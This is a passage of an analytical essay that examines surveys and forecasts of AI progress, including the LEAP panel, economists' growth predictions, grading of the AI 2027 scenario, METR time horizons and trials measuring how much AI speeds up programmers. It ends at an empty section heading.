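LEAP asks its panel questions every month, which is meant to avoid the problem that surveys run every few years soon go out of date. Its 339 experts are 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists, so "the median expert" is the median of a group in which over a third work on policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Murphy and colleagues count people as superforecasters if they finished in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or if they were highly accurate on the public site Good Judgment Open. The tournament and the site both tested people mainly on geopolitics.

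In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2050 if it comes. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Strictly, both groups were forecasting when more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. This means the question can be settled, unlike most arguments about AGI. But forecasters have to predict when the panelists will agree, as well as how AI will progress. Someone who expects AI to meet the definition in 2035, and expects colleagues to argue about it for five years, should answer 2040. Panelists would have plenty to argue about, since a system that met the standard in every mainly non-physical occupation except law would not count.

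The institute announced that experts have updated their timelines, but the change since 2025 that it reported is in answers to a question about AI's impact. Panelists rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which are modest increases given how much models improved in the nine months between surveys. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

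The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are more informative, because anyone can compare them with the trend. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey wave began. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, the rate in METR's original paper. The median expert also expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes 1.2 doublings, so this forecast implies that each doubling after 2026 will take 2.5 to 3.25 years. If the horizon instead kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours in September 2027.

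The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply just after 2026, but a simpler explanation is that many of them worked out the nearer date from METR's chart and guessed the later one. The superforecasters' median date for eight hours was 2028, and the public's was 2037. On 8 May, three days before the survey wave closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so the forecast for the end of the year had nearly come true.

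### A vote share reported as a probability

In LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. They predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose "rapid" and 28% "slow". When the institute published the results that November, it described these predicted shares as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

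The share of votes a panelist predicts for a scenario can differ from the probability they give it of being the majority's choice. A panelist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, and so would one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. But the first panelist gives "rapid" no chance of being the majority's choice, while the second gives it a 23% chance. The two quantities are sure to match only if the whole panel will agree, which is unlikely for a question this vague.

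A reader pointed out the error, and titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* models, pursued the issue and later published a full account of it. The institute corrected its report in December 2025. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. This is accurate, but it is hard to see how a government or company could use the number. Quotations of "a 23% chance" come from the withdrawn version.

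The same reader objected that panelists had no option for less progress than the slow scenario, in which AI can do about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots can make coffee and unload the dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected very little progress could choose "slow". The author added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

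The reply is logically correct, but calling the lowest option "slow" still suggests that large advances are the cautious view. The scenarios also tie together abilities that improve at different speeds. By November 2026, models' time horizon on METR's checkable software tasks was well beyond the one day described in the slow scenario. A panelist in 2030 may have to choose a single scenario even if AI is excellent at programming and robots are still clumsy.

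### What economists expect from the same technology

Karger and colleagues used similar scenarios in their survey of economic forecasts, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They report the answers as the probability that each scenario will be the best match in 2030. On average, economists gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical, giving 45% to slow progress and 13% to rapid.

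The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Participants had to give reasons, and the researchers went back to people whose forecasts contradicted one another. These demands kept the sample small. Of 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished (3%), and the researchers kept 69 economists and 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes. The sample also included 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The institute's summary refers to "leading economists", but only two of the 69 came from its list of well-known economists, and 63% had never published in one of the discipline's top five journals. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and the researchers corrected for this by weighting.

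The groups gave these medians for the middle of the century:

| Group | Growth a year, 2045–49 | Same, rapid AI progress | Adults in the labour force, 2050 | Same, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

For some other measures, the economists' forecasts for 2050 are available for every scenario:

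| Economists' median for 2050 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in labour productivity a year | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 25% | 45% | 62% | 40% |

The economists expect faster AI progress to shrink the share of adults in the labour force but barely change the unemployment rate. That rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it leaves out those who give up looking and leave the labour force. The economists forecast that 59.2% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050 under slow progress, about four points more than under rapid progress. At today's population, the difference is roughly 11 million people.

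The economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 61%, yet they forecast growth of only 2.5% a year to 2030. They forecast 3.3% for the rapid scenario. If that scenario has a 14% chance, growth in the other two must average about 2.4% to give 2.5% overall, though this is rough because it mixes medians and averages. So the typical economist expects US growth to stay near its recent rate of 2.4% a year, even though the most likely scenario has robotaxis that can go anywhere people drive and AI that can do almost any freelance programming job of up to five days.

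Eight of nine official and private growth forecasts for the same years were between 1.9% and 2.1%, so the economists may be expecting AI to offset an ageing population and other drags on growth. In their written reasons, they most often mentioned how long electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity, but also trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of power and chips. Karger and colleagues note that some economists thought social unrest or large numbers of people leaving work could reduce growth in the rapid scenario.

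People's answers to worded questions can give a different impression from their numerical forecasts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. Yet in Karger and colleagues' survey, the public forecast more adults in the labour force than the economists did, both with and without rapid AI progress. The samples and questions differ, and economists know that an ageing population will shrink the labour force regardless of AI. Participants also saw past figures before answering, which may have drawn the public's forecasts towards those figures.

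Forecasts can also be misreported. Stanford HAI's report gives the forecast share of US work hours that AI will assist in 2030 as 80% for experts and 10% for the public. In LEAP, the median expert forecast was 18% and the public's was 10%, so the 80% looks like a mistake. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also forecast 10%.

### How much the choice of respondents matters

In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to the US public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), lists samples of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, so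 chance can't explain gaps this large.

Anthropic's staff know things that the public doesn't, including how its unreleased models perform. They also get more out of AI. On tasks that suit it, 59% of staff said AI cut the time to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use it at work. But many of them write software, which is one of the things AI does best, and they may generalise too readily from it. People who expect fast progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and the company benefits if others share their view. The survey can't separate what staff have learned from what they believed when they applied.

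LEAP's results look quite different. In its first three waves, the researchers compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on every relevant question. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (about 8%) showed a statistically significant difference, little more than the 5% expected by chance. One reason may be that only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The industry experts also answered about a year before Anthropic's staff did. "AI industry experts" is therefore too broad a category to predict a person's answers, and a survey of one leading company is a poor guide to the industry.

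Anthropic's economists also put each person's answers about AI into a model of the economy. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* reports that the median result for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. When Karger and colleagues asked directly for growth forecasts, the median was 2.4% for the public and 2.5% for AI experts. The samples differ, but the difference in method probably accounts for much of the gap. Most people either expect obstacles that the model leaves out or have never worked out what their beliefs about AI would mean for the economy.

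The two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about why people disagree. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that this link is about equally strong among staff and the public. They conclude that the two groups disagree much more about what AI will be able to do than about how it will affect jobs. Karger and colleagues found that economists' long-run disagreement was mostly about the effects of highly capable AI. Both findings can be right, because the Anthropic study compared two groups chosen for their very different experience of AI, while the economists had similar experience of AI and were disagreeing about their own subject.

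### What expertise adds

AI researchers know which methods are improving and which have already failed, which should help them forecast the next few years. But there is little sign that having more of this knowledge changes their long-range forecasts. Grace and colleagues found that neither years in the field nor citation count significantly affected the date a researcher predicted for high-level machine intelligence. LEAP's experts and superforecasters, who have very different skills, gave median dates for AGI only three years apart.

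Expertise can also make people overrate the difficulty of their own work. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name one of the last occupations that machines would be able to take over. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of science, health care and management. People can also make poor forecasts about workplaces they know well. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount, but 14% reported a reduction a year later.

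A small pilot survey gives a better idea of where specialists and good general forecasters disagree. In August 2025 METR, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, published forecasts from eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The forecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The simulation models predict this kind of threefold acceleration when AI automates AI research. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

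When the participants were then asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. METR took this as a sign that such evidence would resolve most of the disagreement. But almost all the change came from the superforecasters, and it is odd that the specialists hardly reacted to what should be strong evidence for the acceleration. They may have expected such results anyway, or the median of eight people may be too noisy to interpret. Results above human level on RE-Bench's day-long problems would have changed neither group's forecasts much, because many participants already expected them by 2027.

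The two groups still disagreed widely about what would happen outside the laboratory. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. For every event, the specialists' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when supposing a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. The specialists mostly assumed that the acceleration meant AGI and that AGI would transform energy use, while the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent that.

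METR chose its specialists for their experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and people who take up that work are probably more inclined than most people to think AI is important. Their knowledge is also of limited use here, because how quickly a country can build power stations depends on engineering, money and politics. The superforecasters built their record in tournaments about world events. That may make them good at judging ordinary change, but their record includes few events as unusual as the ones METR asked about.

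## How earlier forecasts of AI progress have turned out

In 2022, superforecasters and specialists made competing forecasts about AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants and 172 questions about threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two sides discussed their forecasts for four months and that neither changed the other's views much. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had resolved.

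### How to score a probability

If someone gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been a good one. Forecasters therefore compare their records with a penalty called the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, defines it for one forecast as

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

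Forecasters do best under this rule by stating what they really believe. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 70% chance. If they answer 70%, their expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% raises it to 0.30, and hedging to 50% raises it to 0.25.

The same calculation shows why a score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. A critic once called Metaculus's record on yes-or-no AI questions "near chance". Metaculus replied that the critic could only reach this conclusion by picking a small subset of its questions or by treating a score of 0.207 as a coin flip. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get almost exactly that score on questions where the best possible forecast is 70%. Metaculus was judging its own record, but its arithmetic is correct.

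### The tournament's AI questions

One question in the tournament was how well AI would do on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Experts gave the actual result a probability of 21.4%, and superforecasters gave it 9.3%. The penalties are (0.214 − 1)² = 0.62 for experts and (0.093 − 1)² = 0.82 for superforecasters. The table adds the other three AI results that the institute highlighted.

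| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' penalty | Superforecasters' penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
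| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Both groups did much worse than someone who answered 50% every time, though the comparison is a little harsh. For the three benchmarks, the probabilities are presumably those that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. Even a forecaster whose median was exactly right would then have given 50% and received a penalty of 0.25.

The experts clearly did better than the superforecasters. How strongly this supports their view depends on whether the four results are independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. But the same language models improved at all of these tasks at the same time. If the only surprise was that language models improved quickly, the results favour the experts' view by about 2.5 to 1, the ratio of the average probabilities.

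The climate questions also suggest caution. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. Specialists may simply expect their own technology to advance quickly, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

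Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either.

### Forecasts for 2025

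Forecasters did better over a single year. In a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI later checked. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so the group was far more optimistic about the technology than most people.

| Quantity | When forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
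|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
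| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(The first, second and fifth starting values include OpenAI's o3, whose results appeared while the survey was open.)

The two forecasts that weren't about test results were the furthest off, one too high and the other too low. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling it, the high end of what many respondents expected, gives only $19.2 billion.

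Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models in four areas. OpenAI stopped rating one of them, persuasion, in April 2025, so that forecast can't be scored. For the other three, the median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the average penalty was 0.26, slightly worse than for answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show that the forecasters had no skill, but they did much worse on these than on benchmarks.

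Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress too. *2025 in AI predictions*, one of a yearly series of checks on public predictions, reports that those about 2025 mostly overestimated it. It also notes that people who expect impressive advances are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future. In the tournament, by contrast, the organisers chose the participants and everyone answered set questions. Whether forecasters seem too cautious or too bold therefore depends a lot on whose forecasts one collects.

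### Grading AI 2027

A detailed scenario is harder to score because it doesn't give a probability for each event. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, instead estimated how fast real progress had been compared with progress in the scenario. If the scenario reaches some level in six months and the world takes twelve, the pace is 50%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the overall pace of measurable progress at about 65%.

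The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the forecasting group's 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace in a mistaken graph that the group had shared widely. The time-horizon forecast could therefore be judged right or much too fast, depending on which of the two is used for comparison.

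The averaging method also affected the result. Grouping the predictions by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and to their credit they preferred the lower figures.

They raised the grade to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change in what they counted. In August they left out old predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, among which the SWE-bench prediction had been badly wrong. Leaving these out makes sense for measuring the present pace, but it makes the new grade a poor measure of the whole scenario's accuracy. The group also acknowledged that the scenario's account of mid-2026 was less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects into one national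 effort, as it does in the scenario, and the leading American companies had not reached the predicted level of security.

The authors convert the grade into a date by dividing the scenario's timeline by the pace of progress so far. The scenario's final acceleration begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, at the end of 2027. At 70% it would begin in October 2027, and at 90% in March 2027. The calculation assumes that the pace so far will continue, even though the scenario predicts that AI will greatly speed up its own development. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's estimate of this speedup at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario, although AI's help with research had been one of the areas furthest behind in February.

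No outsider seems to have graded the scenario item by item. A reader posted a grade of 70% from ChatGPT in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, but ChatGPT had produced it by adjusting the authors' 65%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), is the closest thing to an independent test. It compares the scenario with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. The scenario's 80% time horizons were 111 and 114 times as long as those Naam derived for the two companies.

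Most of this gap arises because real work is messier than METR's tasks, and has little to do with the scenario. Horizons that Naam estimated from METR's results for comparable models were also far too long, by factors of 33 and 41. Dividing the scenario's ratios by these puts its horizons at about three times METR's. With a doubling time of around four months, the world would have fallen roughly six months behind the scenario in the year and a half since publication. It would therefore be moving at about two thirds of the scenario's pace, close to the authors' first grade. This is only a rough check, but it uses an outsider's figures.

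### Two forecasts of time horizons in 2026

On 14 January 2026, when the record 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra retracted the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if the horizon could still be measured by then.

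So far Cotra's retracted forecast looks more accurate than its replacement. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. If that figure keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 35 hours on 31 December, which is within Cotra's original range. METR changed its tasks during the year, and estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain, but even applying ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction would put the 27-hour figure between 12 and 62 hours.

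The retraction relied heavily on one measurement with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's second reason was that AI agents had already written a web browser and a compiler, which take people weeks or months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on such work are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while its author had expected them to be four times as long. But Cotra's guess of 100 hours explicitly excluded this kind of work, so the browser and the compiler were weaker evidence for that guess than they seemed.

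The LEAP panel made the opposite mistake and underestimated the pace of progress. Its median forecast was that the 80% horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and it had nearly done so by May. At METR's usual ratio between the two measures, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours, so the panel's year-end figure is probably already too low. At the present doubling time, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by about February 2027, whereas the median expert expected that in 2030.

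### When forecasters change their minds

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published unusually full records of their past forecasts. The table gives their median dates for AGI, as collected by the AI Futures Project. The last row is calculated from the project's statement in April 2026 that both medians had shifted to dates about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
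| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

The definitions vary somewhat. Kokotajlo's 2018 date, for example, is a guess based on a 30% chance by 2040. But both forecasters clearly moved their dates much earlier in the years up to 2024, later during 2025, and earlier again in November 2026.

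They weren't the only ones to push their forecasts later in 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also called AGI "a decade away" that year. The AI Futures Project cited METR's new measurements and the success of Claude Code as reasons for moving its forecasts earlier again in 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reached annualised revenue of $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* also starts its account of the year with revenue and METR's graph.

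A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If someone gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance but is sure that next year's news will raise this to 40%, they already have reason to say 40%. In general, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A long run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that the forecaster has been reacting too little to each piece of news.

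The rule applies to probabilities, not to medians. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, the median moves one year later with each year that it doesn't arrive, even if forecasters have made no mistakes. This could explain only about one year of Kokotajlo's move in 2025, from 2027 to the end of 2030. Part of Lifland's move that year came from correcting mistakes in the group's model.

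Waiting can't explain moves to earlier dates. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, by 29 years in total. A reader who had noticed the pattern could have improved on each of the first few dates by choosing an earlier one. Choosing an earlier date would have failed in the summer of 2025, and choosing a later one would have failed in early 2026. Past revisions are better evidence of how uncertain a date is than of which way it will move next. Lifland's median moved by four years within nine months of *AI 2027*'s publication, so the present one is likely to move by years as well.

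### From next year's scores to distant dates

RAND's April 2026 review, by Sarma and colleagues, concludes that the field lacks resolved forecasts of AGI and independent checks of its most influential models. The review cites an analysis of 95 older predictions of AI's arrival, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. It also reports that nobody outside the original teams has systematically reproduced the models' results or looked for coding errors. A volunteer, titotal, had done much of this for *AI 2027*'s model, and the errors that turned up are a good argument for checking models routinely.

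Without resolved long-range forecasts, people use short-range ones instead. These are useful when rival views of the distant future imply different outcomes for next year, but often the views don't differ that soon. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. In the tournament, short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks.

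Short-range errors can still be informative when they are repeatedly in the same direction. In July 2022, Lifland moved his AGI forecast from 2060 to 2050 after badly underestimating progress on MATH and MMLU. This was sensible, since someone who repeatedly underestimates AI progress has probably set later dates too late as well. But the inference assumes that benchmark progress brings AGI closer at a known rate, and a forecaster's accuracy on one-year questions doesn't test that assumption.

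The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the experts' penalty will be 0.83 and the superforecasters' 0.98, and the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he hasn't, the penalties will be 0.008 and 0.0001, and the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one, which would do little to settle the disagreement.

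## Whether test results carry over to real work

In spring 2025, the best AI models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that took a skilled person about an hour. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people were still writing their own. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), Anson Ho of Epoch AI used this puzzle to explain why a model can do well on tests but be of limited use at work.

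Ho's main explanation is that a time horizon for one kind of task poorly predicts the horizons for other kinds. Someone who measured horizons on chess in the early 1990s would have concluded that computers could do work lasting hours or days. METR's tasks are mostly software, and by some estimates people could do only about 35% of the tasks in the US economy remotely.

Real work also depends on context that a model may not have. To answer an email about a possible job, the writer needs to know what the two people discussed last time and what they each want. A model can write a fluent reply in seconds without knowing either. To give it that knowledge, people might have to record their conversations, which would raise privacy problems. METR's tasks mostly avoid this difficulty because the instructions contain what the model needs. Kwa and colleagues devised a 16-point scale of messiness, on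 which their longer tasks average 3.2 and writing a good research paper might score between 9 and 15.

Automatic grading also misses much of what an employer wants. When METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a few real software tasks, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review.

Ho thinks real work often requires a success rate of 95% or more, but the value of a lower rate depends on how long the results take to check. Suppose a task takes four hours by hand and checking the AI's attempt takes one. If the model succeeds half the time, the worker spends one hour checking and an average of two hours redoing failures. The total is three hours instead of four, an uplift of 1.33. At 80% success, the average falls to 1.8 hours, an uplift of 2.2. If checking takes two hours, the model with a 50% success rate saves no time. A model with a four-hour time horizon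 could therefore provide anything from no uplift to a large one, so researchers have to measure uplift separately.

### METR's trials with programmers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who were paid $150 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), an uplift factor of about 0.84. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

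That result is now history, because the models of the time had horizons of around an hour. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.2x |
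| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both intervals include zero, so chance could explain the apparent gains. But METR thinks the figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

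Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can make the measured uplift much too low. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. Seven go into the trial, where AI cuts the time by 18%, so METR measures an uplift of 1.22. The developer does the other three outside the trial, with AI, in one hour each. All ten tasks then take about 60 hours instead of 100, and the true uplift is 1.66. METR argues that the bias is limited because only a minority of people and tasks were missing, but in this example leaving out three of the ten tasks lowers the measured gain from 66% to 22%.

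The study also had a developer who finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while their agents ran and found it hard to report how long each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable".

The first trial may have had a milder version of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks from the study, as well as large open-ended ones where AI might have helped more. The 19% slowdown is still the best measurement from that period, but it applies to the tasks that developers were willing to risk doing without AI.

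### Self-reported uplift

Surveys avoid the difficulty of getting people to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate for the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI as without it, depending on how METR worded the question.

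The speedup on tasks people do with AI overstates the gain in what they produce, because AI changes which tasks they choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day by hand, but if the chart is of little use, the research has hardly advanced.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower figures than any other group. Of the seven respondents who gave at least two answers of tenfold or more, METR could see the work of two and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also contain too many enthusiasts.

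Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 4 in March 2026. The company's surveys have been small, with fewer than 20 people for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and 130 in a Slack poll for Mythos Preview. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In the 2025 trial, developers estimated their uplift at 1.2 when it was measured at 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their true uplift was a little under 3, but nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size.

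Thomas Kwa tried to get round people's impressions by using a figure that Anthropic published about its code. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumes that research output depends on both code and everything else a researcher does:

uplift = M^β

M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If that share was half and AI helped with nothing else, the uplift is √8, or 2.8. Kwa found that the uplift hardly depends on how easily coding can replace other research work, staying between 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions. If coding replaces other work easily, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up in coding is enough to explain the extra code. If it doesn't, they move to other work, and the speed-up in coding must be much larger.

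The weak point is the assumption that eight times as much code is worth eight times as much. Developers in METR's first trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI inflates line counts by the same factor at Anthropic, the real increase is 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more detailed version of the model gives an uplift of about 2. Researchers may also be writing code they wouldn't have bothered to write before. Kwa's best guess for the uplift was 2.5, which some colleagues at METR disagreed with.

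### Real freelance projects

AI's usefulness can be judged by whether it makes workers faster, and also by whether a client would be as happy with its work as with a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests the second by having AI agents attempt real freelance projects that people were paid to do. Human judges then decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's.

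In October 2025 the best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort that November, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This is better evidence about work than a score on automatically graded exercises, because clients wanted these projects and people judge the whole result. But freelance projects are more clearly defined than most jobs, since a client has to describe the work well enough for an outsider to do it. They therefore depend much less on the context that Ho thinks AI lacks. A client would also have to check which results are among the 41% before relying on them. The score therefore doesn't mean that AI could take over 41% of freelancers' work, and whether AI has affected their employment is a separate question.

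### The pace of progress at Anthropic

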